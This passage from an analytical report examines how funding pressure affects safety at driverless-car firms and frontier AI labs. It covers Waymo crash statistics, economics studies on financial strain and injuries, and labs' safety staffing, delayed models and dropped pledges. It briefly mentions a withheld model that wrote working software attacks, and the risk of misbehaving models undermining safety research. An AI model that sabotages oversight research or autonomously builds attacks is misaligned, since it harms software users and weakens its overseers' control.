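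Waymo then expanded much faster. In February 2026 it served six metropolitan areas and raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By September it was in 15 cities. In October it borrowed $5 billion, its first loan, and planned to use some of the money to increase its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

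Alphabet could still afford prolonged losses at Waymo. The division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit. The loan gives Waymo less time. Its interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark, according to a report cited in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026), so the margin alone costs Waymo more than $260 million a year however fast it grows.

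### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of fault. For the human figures, it uses police records from the same areas and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about a third of injury crashes never reach the police. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

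| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The data are much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over this distance.

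Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, although it publishes the data and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The human drivers it compares against include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober taxi driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day and leaves out freeways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, provides an outside check on Waymo's safety in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

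The results for individual cities agree less well. The first three columns below come from Waymo and cover injury crashes. The last is the IIHS estimate for all crashes that people would normally report.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate | IIHS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
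| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The two studies cover different crashes and periods, and the IIHS had little data for Austin. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have about the same injury crash rate as in other cities, but the company's estimate of the human rate is two to three times as high as in most of them. With the Los Angeles benchmark, the reduction in San Francisco would be 73% instead of 90%. San Francisco's dense streets may well be that dangerous, but the 90% figure depends heavily on the benchmark.

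Faster expansion does not seem to have raised Waymo's crash rate, at least on ordinary streets. Waymo's page also gives an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these figures from the latest totals leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Better software, different cities or changes in how Waymo counts crashes could all have contributed to the fall.

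### Waymo's trouble on the freeways

Crash rates miss some kinds of failure. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall in June after its cars had entered closed construction zones more than a dozen times. It later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into another closed section of freeway, and the next day one tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic.

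The California DMV barred Waymo from offering driverless freeway rides on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended them in every other market and recalled all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said a construction-zone incident on 5 November had caused no injuries or collisions.

Another repair may have failed. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses. A year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

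The school-bus and construction-zone problems began before the October loan, which weakens the case for blaming the new investors and lenders. More driving also gives rare failures more chances to appear. Still, Waymo put its cars back on freeways with a repair that did not work, and it was planning a fleet five times as large when the DMV intervened.

Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. In early December Waymo was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, 11% higher than in February, according to CFi.CN's *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026).

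### Did secure money make Waymo safer?

The comparison fits the view that secure funding permits caution. Waymo had eleven years before its public launch, while Uber's unit was trying to start a service after three. Differences in regulation explain little of the contrast, because Waymo operated under the same weak rules as Uber in Arizona and alongside Cruise in San Francisco.

Cruise spent billions of dollars that it had not earned and had a profitable parent, so the amount of money does not explain its safety problems either. Its backers accepted those losses but also set ambitious targets for launch and revenue. However, SoftBank's launch condition cannot have caused the mistakes of October 2023, because SoftBank had sold its shares by then.

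Waymo also had better technology. The New York Times reported that in early 2018 Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently, but the gap is enormous. A company that far ahead can be careful without falling behind, whoever funds it. Waymo's good record may in turn have kept its investors patient.

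With only three companies, the one with the most secure funding could plausibly have had the best safety record by chance. The odds of that would be one in three if funding had no effect on safety. Outsiders also cannot compare crash rates across all three. The IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 89 involving Waymo cars, but only Waymo had disclosed how far its cars had driven. A developer could also lose its backers without a notorious accident, as Argo AI did when Ford and Volkswagen closed it in 2022.

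### What carries over to AI models

Uber's staffing choice closely parallels AI firms' choice of how to divide scarce chips between safety tests and training. GM's reversal is also relevant to any AI developer that depends on a parent company, including Google DeepMind, which has the same parent as Waymo.

The people hurt worst in the Uber and Cruise accidents were pedestrians, not customers. Like driverless car companies, AI firms face weak commercial pressure to protect people who aren't their customers. But harm from an AI model can be much harder to trace than a car crash, which usually has an identifiable victim, a location and often a video.

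An even larger difference is that driverless car firms need operating permits. California stopped Cruise within weeks of its crash and Waymo's freeway service within days of the November incidents, without waiting for investors or courts. Permits also slow expansion before any incident happens. The state's utilities regulator took until August 2026 to approve a request that Waymo had filed in January, according to CPUC (2026). US AI firms need no comparable permit to release a model, so they have more freedom to trade safety for speed.

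Waymo could also open one city at a time and learn from its mistakes there. An AI firm can begin with a few trusted customers, but a general release may reach millions of people in a day, and nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

Waymo gave up little by being cautious once its rivals had fallen behind or withdrawn, whereas the leading AI firms are often only months apart. Alphabet's patience with Waymo is therefore weak evidence that it would let its AI division lose a close race for the sake of safety.

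## What happens to safety when funding tightens

Three driverless-car companies are too few to show whether a shortage of money makes a firm more dangerous. Economists have looked for the effect in airlines, factories, coal mines and product recalls, where failures are common enough to count. Most studies link financial trouble to more harm, typically 5% to 15% more. But a firm may neglect safety because it lacks cash or because its managers are under pressure to hit a short-term target, and that pressure can exist at a rich firm too.

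### When cash is short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so the cost of an accident could not have caused the low margin. She also controlled for flight length, experience, difficult routes and the general improvement in safety. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

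The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline's good years with its own bad years, which counts against the idea that good managers produce both profit and safety. It seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and she found no clear link at the largest. She suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may find it easier to raise money. The main weakness is that accidents were rare, at about 1.3 a year per airline. Her basic estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

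*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers many more accidents, using injury records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the next year. For a company with 10,000 workers and an average injury rate, that would mean about 436 injuries instead of 413. Injuries did not rise before the debt did, so accidents probably weren't causing the borrowing.

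Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that changed some firms' cash but not others'. A 2004 tax break let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply, the credit crisis of 2007–08 hit firms whose loans were about to fall due, and swings in the oil price changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses. Each time, injuries fell at firms that gained cash and rose at firms that lost it. A change in cash flow worth 15% of a firm's assets moved its injury rate by an estimated 8% to 12%. The oil test covered only 19 exposed companies, and injuries at the firms hit by the credit crisis were already following a different trend from those at other firms, but a single flaw is unlikely to explain all three results.

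Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when they compared the same workplace in different years. The cash may have been a sign of a well-run company rather than the reason for fewer injuries.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found a similar pattern in product recalls, which were more frequent and more serious at firms with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress. The same was true of firms with a lot of debt falling due when the credit crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect measure, though, because a firm short of money might delay one.

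Lenders' power over a firm may affect safety more than the amount it owes. In *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, Yang, Li and Wu (2023) found that more debt meant more product failures among US manufacturers but fewer among Chinese ones. They argue that Chinese lenders have trouble enforcing repayment, so indebted firms there keep investing. The two countries differ in many other ways, but there is similar evidence from within the US. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that US workplaces became more dangerous after firms broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained influence over them. AI firms that borrow to pay for chips could face similar pressure to cut costs.

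### When a target is close

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied companies whose earnings matched stock analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. Workers at these companies had about 12% more injuries than workers at other firms, they wrote in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Managers at these companies probably felt the most pressure, since a small saving could decide whether they met the forecast.

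UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study by Caskey and Ozel of 868 firms from 2002 to 2011. Injuries were higher when firms cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and when each worker produced more. The effect was weaker where injuries cost the firm more, for example through higher insurance premiums or lost government contracts. The study's main weakness is that it had to infer pressure to meet earnings forecasts from whether firms matched them, and some firms match a forecast by luck while others cut corners and still miss.

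Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found they were safest when their profits were far above or below their goal. Each 10% gap between profit and goal reduced the likelihood of an accident by 7%. An airline far below its goal has less cash, but little to gain from skipping an inspection to save a small sum. Rose's results suggest that such an airline should be more dangerous, which conflicts with Madsen's findings for very bad years.

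Private-equity buyouts help separate the effect of tight cash from that of earnings targets, because the buyers usually add a lot of debt to a company but take it off the stock market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examined 244 buyouts of listed US firms between 1997 and 2007. Injuries fell by 11% to 15% over the following four years compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. The fall was smaller where the buyers had added more debt, as the earlier study of debt would predict.

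A former private-equity executive told Cohn and colleagues that buyers sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". After buyouts, injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders had traded often. Cohn and colleagues still call the link with short-term pressure speculative. Buyers choose which companies to buy, and they often monitor operations more closely afterwards, which alone could reduce injuries.

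Coal mines offer the closest parallel to AI, because the extra danger under listed ownership came mainly from unlikely accidents. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, tracked 4,257 US mines to see what changed when listed companies took them over. Safety violations that could lead to low-probability accidents rose by nearly 57%, but those that could lead to the most likely accidents did not increase. Deaths rose sharply, and coal output per hour rose by 13%.

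All of this happened while coal prices were falling. Shareholders then had trouble telling bad luck from bad management, so managers had good reason to raise output by taking risks that would probably have no consequences for them. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever publicly listed, and companies do not choose mines at random, but the study compares the same mines under different owners.

A stock market listing can also make a company safer by exposing it to scrutiny. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found fewer injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones, and attributed this to closer attention from regulators and the media. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed firms. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms with more analyst coverage. Anthropic's listing could therefore help or harm safety, depending on whether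 the people watching it ask about its safety tests or only about its growth.

The table separates the two kinds of pressure.

| Situation | Cash | Short-term target | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm gains from the 2004 tax break | More | No obvious change | Better |
| Earnings just meet the forecast | No obvious change | Close | Worse |
| Airline far below its profit goal | Less | Out of reach | Better |
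| Listed firm bought out with borrowed money | More debt | Removed | Better |
| Mine with a listed owner, falling coal prices | Less | Pressing | Worse |

More cash seems to help, but the third and fourth rows suggest that no longer having to meet a target can help enough to outweigh a shortage of cash. For an AI firm, the weeks before a funding round or a quarterly report could be more dangerous than a year with little cash but no deadline.

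The effect at AI firms could be larger than 5% to 15%, because these studies mostly measure harm that the firm partly pays for. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each workplace injury costs a company about $99,000. An AI firm may pay nothing for harm to a stranger. Pollution is a better comparison in this respect. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US firms released 15% more toxins when they were close to missing or beating a forecast.

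### Four ways to respond when investors lose patience

An AI firm whose investors become less generous can cut work that won't make money soon, earn more from its existing products, gamble on a faster release, or merge with a richer company.

A hypothetical firm earns $10 billion a quarter and spends $20 billion, including $9 billion on computing for new models, $5 billion on computing for customers and $200 million on safety research. Its investors have been covering the $10 billion gap but will now cover only $8 billion, so the firm has to find $2 billion a quarter.

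| Measure | Cash found each quarter |
|---|---|
| Close all safety research | $0.2 billion |
| Sell $1 billion of advertising a year | $0.25 billion |
| Raise prices by 10% and lose 3% of customers | about $0.8 billion |
| Cut computing for new models by a fifth | $1.8 billion |

Cutting safety research saves too little to keep a struggling firm in business. Cutting computing would save much more, but a firm with fixed contracts can't do that quickly, so its managers may start with what they can cut this month, such as staff and outside contractors. Safety research is an easy choice because its benefits come late and are hard to prove. Cohn and Wardlaw explain cuts to factory safety the same way. Tests that customers insist on seeing are more likely to keep their funding.

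Earning more from existing products is probably the least harmful response, since it brings in money without hurrying the next model. But it can tempt a firm to accept customers it would once have refused, or to loosen restrictions that annoy paying users. A firm that runs advertisements in its chat assistant also earns more when people use it for longer, so it loses revenue when a safeguard ends an unhealthy conversation.

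Releasing a model sooner is the most dangerous response to tighter funding, and it makes the most sense for a firm already in trouble. Suppose a firm is worth $200 billion to its owners if it survives and nothing if it doesn't. Skipping half its tests would let it release a model early but add a 2% chance of an accident that would destroy the firm.

| | Firm in trouble | Secure firm |
|---|---|---|
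| Chance of survival if it finishes testing | 50% | 98% |
| Chance of survival if it releases early and has no accident | 70% | 99% |
| Expected value if it finishes testing | $100 billion | $196 billion |
| Expected value if it releases early | $137 billion | $194 billion |
| Owners' choice | Release early | Finish testing |

An early release by either firm exposes the public to the same 2% risk, but only the firm in trouble gains from releasing early. Either more money from investors or a rule requiring it to finish the tests would change its decision.

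A merger can end a cash shortage at once, but its effect on safety depends on the buyer. The buyer might pay for better testing, or it might keep the engineers and dismiss a safety team that duplicates its own. Still, a firm that sells itself early has no reason to gamble, so its owners' willingness to accept a disappointing price could matter a good deal for safety.

### When the whole industry is short of money

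If every firm has less money, they all buy less computing power and new models take longer to arrive. Safety researchers who keep their jobs then have more time to do their work.

Suppose each firm needs 10 months to train its next model and has 100 safety researchers, who do 1,000 researcher-months of work in that time. A 20% cut in computing extends training to 12.5 months. If a firm keeps all its researchers, they can do 1,250 researcher-months of work before the model is ready. If it dismisses 20, the remaining 80 can still do 1,000. If it dismisses half, the remaining 50 can do only 625. In this simple case, a shortage increases the safety work done before the model is ready only when firms cut safety research by a smaller percentage than computing.

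When funding tightens, firms may well cut safety research first. Anthropic, for instance, cannot cancel most of its large computing contracts. A firm in that position will keep using its chips even if its investors become nervous, but it can dismiss researchers within weeks. AI development could therefore continue at full speed for a year or more after safety budgets shrink.

A funding shortage also seldom hits every firm equally. Google can draw on its advertising profits and Anthropic on its new cash. If OpenAI alone had to buy less computing power, the race would slow only a little, and OpenAI would have more reason to take risks to catch up.

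### Funding in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply that autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors worried about how firms would finance AI and whether it would earn enough, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

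The Bank of England warned later that month that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If lenders became less willing to lend to these companies, AI firms could lose a source of investment and some of their future computing power.

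Investors had become choosier, but they had not left the industry altogether. Anthropic held its record share sale in the middle of the sell-off. According to Pejic, its shares slumped to about $82 in late November, just below the offer price, then passed $110 on 1 December.

OpenAI was in a weaker position. Pejic describes the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking as a reduced target, and doubts that a public share sale would come close to it. He thinks the company is caught in a "down-round trap". Selling new shares at a lower valuation than before, known as a down round, can make other investors doubt a firm, which makes the next round harder.

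OpenAI's annualised revenue figure dropped by $20 billion in October, which may have damaged its credibility. Dina dates the lower figure to the end of September, and the higher one may have been a forecast for the end of the year. If so, OpenAI had not lost any revenue, but investors still had a reason to be cautious about its next forecast.

Of the four responses, OpenAI has most clearly chosen to earn more from its existing products. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, well before the autumn sell-off. Landymore reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the idea "unsettling" and said he would use it only as a last resort. In August, advertising was bringing in about $1 billion a year, or roughly $250 million a quarter, which is about 2% of OpenAI's third-quarter adjusted loss. The company has also pushed AI agents and sales to businesses, which matter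 far more to its finances.

OpenAI had not cut its total spending by the end of September. Adding its adjusted losses to its revenue gives spending of about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third, a 24% increase. Its revenue was growing faster than its costs, but investors were still funding its expansion.

None of these results shows whether OpenAI cut or protected its safety work. The press accounts give its revenue, losses and prices, but not its safety spending or the share of chips its safety researchers receive. The third quarter also ended before the worst of the sell-off, so the third-quarter results would not include any cuts that followed.

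### Would two or three firms be safer?

Pejic expects the market to narrow to Anthropic and Google. In several of the racing models discussed earlier, fewer competitors would mean less danger, although in Polborn's, adding competitors beyond the second makes firms less reckless.

A smaller group could reach an agreement more easily. If every firm checks that the others keep their promises, five firms have ten relationships to monitor, three have three, and two have one. Government inspectors could also study each firm more closely. Rose's finding that profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines might reflect closer inspection.

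The surviving firms would probably have higher profit margins too, so they could afford more testing and pass some of its cost on to customers. But they wouldn't have to spend the extra money on safety. The railways remained dangerous after they consolidated, except where the law required a particular improvement.

When there are fewer firms, each failure also affects more customers. Suppose each AI firm has a 2% chance a year of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw, and failures are independent. If five firms each serve a fifth of customers, three must fail in the same year to affect at least half of customers, and the chance of that is less than 0.01%. If two firms each serve half, one failure is enough, and the chance is about 4%. In practice, AI firms use similar methods and could share the same flaw, so the real difference would be smaller.

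If tighter funding left only two or three frontier firms, people who noticed danger would have fewer ways to act on it. A customer who distrusted one supplier would have only one or two others to choose from, and a safety researcher who resigned in protest would have fewer places to work. A government that relied on two companies for its defence and public services might hesitate to stop either from releasing a model.

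Two surviving firms could also race harder than five if they believed one of them was about to win everything. Developers of open-weight models would still be close behind, so neither firm could count on customers to wait while it finished its tests. Consolidation would therefore be much more likely to help if a common safety rule bound the remaining firms.

How a firm leaves the market also affects safety. OpenAI could merge while it still had enough cash to finish testing its models, or it could keep competing until its money had nearly run out. Holding out might lead to the same two-firm market a year later, but in the meantime a leading developer would have little to lose by taking risks.

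## What frontier AI firms spend on safety and what they have given up for it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not publish safety budgets. Outsiders have counted safety staff and graded the companies' policies, but neither method measures how much a company would sacrifice for safety. Better evidence comes from the models that companies have delayed or withheld, and from the promises they dropped once keeping them became expensive.

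### Safety staff

The best-known count of safety staff is a "rough estimate" by Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). She found about 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of her column. The summary also says she did not disclose how she counted them.

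Estimates of a firm's safety staff depend heavily on which jobs are counted. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which covers only technical safety research, listed 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Mentat's figure for OpenAI may include people who test models by attacking them before release, deal with abuse by users or write policy.

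The companies could settle the question of how much they spend on safety, but they haven't. In a survey for its regular *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked developers how many technical safety staff they had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+".

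Headcounts are also becoming a less informative measure of safety effort. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told prospective shareholders its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". Fifty researchers with plenty of chips may now get more done than 200 who have few. Anthropic warned that misbehaving models could undermine that research, so it still needs people to check the results.

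### Pay and computing power

The payroll for safety staff is small relative to these companies' spending. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers. The table compares what 200 people would cost at that rate and at two lower ones with the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

| Assumed yearly cost per person | Cost of 200 people | Share of OpenAI's 2025 spending |
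|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 billion | 0.6% |
| $3 million | $0.6 billion | 1.8% |
| $10 million | $2 billion | 5.9% |

The last row is close to an upper limit, since few employees earn that much. But none of the rows includes computing power, which could easily cost more than the staff.

Nolan found that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks, but the published analyses of the company's accounts do not report a total for safety. The closest figure is the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, which presumably covers both safety experiments and the training of new models. Outsiders can't tell how much of that went to safety computing, but a 5% share would be about $485 million over the six months and a 20% share about $1.9 billion.

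OpenAI has published some dollar figures, but only for work outside the company. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had set aside $2 million for independent research on AI and mental health. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year. That money is for health research as well as AI safety, and it doesn't fund longer testing of OpenAI's next model.

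### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents, news reports and survey answers about nine developers up to 3 June. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score on a scale where C is 2.0 and B is 3.0.

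| Developer | Main source of money | Overall score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors, and increasingly customers | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Investors | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company's profits | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Its own advertising profits | 1.32 | C- | F |
| xAI | Parent company, SpaceX | 0.65 | D | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The experts thought even the leading firms' plans were inadequate, and they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

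The grades partly measure openness. A company that does careful safety work in private scores worse than one that publishes it, and the institute admits that it can't verify most of what companies say. The institute also has its own views, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which xAI did not. But these are only two of 37 indicators, so they can't explain the wide gap between Anthropic and xAI.

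The survey also gives some idea of how much time companies allow for testing. OpenAI said outside safety tests of its model finished only after many of its own staff had begun using it. Two companies chose "more than two weeks" over "more than three weeks" as the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release.

### Delayed and withheld models

Anthropic delayed the start of training for a new base model, the general model from which it builds its products, by more than a month to improve protection against model theft. It disclosed the delay in its October IPO filing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company warned in its final prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative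 to competitors and reduce revenue growth.

If the release was also delayed by a month, and a rival took as many sales as in the earlier illustration, the delay cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion in revenue. Employing all 373 people in Olson's count for a year, at $1 million each, would cost about a third as much. The delay could have cost much less, because Anthropic could have used the idle chips to serve customers and might have made up some of the time later.

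This is still the clearest case of a company giving up time for security, but it is weaker evidence of concern for the public. A thief with the model's files could use them to harm people, but could also sell Anthropic's main product without paying to develop it, so shareholders have good reason to approve of spending a month on preventing the theft.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and could write working attacks on its own, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public in June. New models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so keeping its best one off the public market for two months was probably expensive. But a very capable model may also be expensive to run when chips are scarce,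 and news of Mythos's abilities was good publicity.

Days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend it and Mythos 5, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic's suspension doesn't count as safety spending, because the company did not choose it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes the same distinction, arguing that a deliberate pause would delay the next model's release rather than withdraw the last model.

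OpenAI first held back a model in February 2019, when it judged GPT-2, a text generator, too dangerous to release in full. It released the model in stages over the rest of the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* credits the decision to the policy team led by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to sell at the time, so it gave up very little by waiting.

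OpenAI's later delays did not cost it much either. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). It spent much of that time on safety, but no competitor was selling a model as good. In July 2025 Altman postponed a free open-weight model for more safety tests, and OpenAI released it about three weeks later than planned. The company would not have earned much directly from the model, and it could not have recalled the files once people had downloaded them.

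Google's clearest case is older, and its caution did not last. It had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT appeared but had not released them widely. In December 2022 its AI chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google faced more reputational risk than a start-up and had to be more conservative, as CNBC reported in *Google execs warn company's reputation could suffer if it moves too fast on AI-chat technology* (2022). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than two months later. In March 2023 two employees who reviewed Google's AI products tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to The New York Times' *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023). Google still launched Bard, as an experiment with limited access.

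| Model | Decision | Probable cost at the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI released it in stages | Very little, since OpenAI had nothing to sell |
| Google's chatbots, to 2022 | Google kept them mostly private | Little until ChatGPT launched, then its lead |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | OpenAI waited about seven months | Modest, since no rival sold anything as good |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | OpenAI added about three weeks for tests | Little direct revenue |
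| Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic withheld it from the public | Two months of sales, less the cost of serving them |
| Anthropic's new base model, disclosed in 2026 | Anthropic started training over a month late | Up to a month's progress in a close race |

Most of the earlier delays came when the company had no close rival. The two Anthropic cases are more impressive because it had several.

Anthropic also gave up revenue when it refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost a contract that the Defense Department had valued at up to $200 million. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for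 a rehearing.

The contract was worth barely 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but the dispute could do more damage than that. Anthropic warned investors that it could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. It also said that its safety views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Investors still put a record sum into its November listing. They seem to have accepted restrictions on how customers used the product, at least while sales to other customers were growing.

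### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem over four years.

Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reports that the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

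The promise was also vague, because a "20% pledge" could mean at least three different amounts. Suppose a firm has 100 units of computing power in the first year and triples its capacity every year, which gives it 4,000 units over four years. A fifth of that total would be 800 units. A fifth of the first year's capacity, provided every year, would be 80 units. If the firm provided that fifth only once and spread it over four years, the team would get 20 units, or 0.5% of the total.

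OpenAI probably broke the promise because ChatGPT's success had made every chip valuable for serving customers and training the next model. A lack of investors was not the cause, since Microsoft had agreed to put billions of dollars into the company six months before the promise, and generous funding had expanded the company's ambitions faster than its supply of chips.

Neglecting the team also lost the company Leike, who joined Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune took his move as a sign that a company's record on safety could help it recruit. Some safety spending may therefore be worthwhile for the talent it attracts, particularly at Anthropic, which employed only about 2,000 people in early 2026, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026).

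### Promises to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). The argument has some force, because if Anthropic stopped and less careful companies took its customers, the most advanced models might become more dangerous. An empty promise could also mislead the public about how much protection it had.

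Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful mainly when rivals keep going, because that is when a company would otherwise carry on. One of the Index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on an effective altruism forum, claims the company had already removed smaller commitments, including one to plan for pauses, without openly admitting it.

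Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks before it dropped the pledge and so made costly delay less likely. Given that timing, fear of losing ground to rivals explains the decision better than fear of running out of money, and it is also the reason Kaplan gave.

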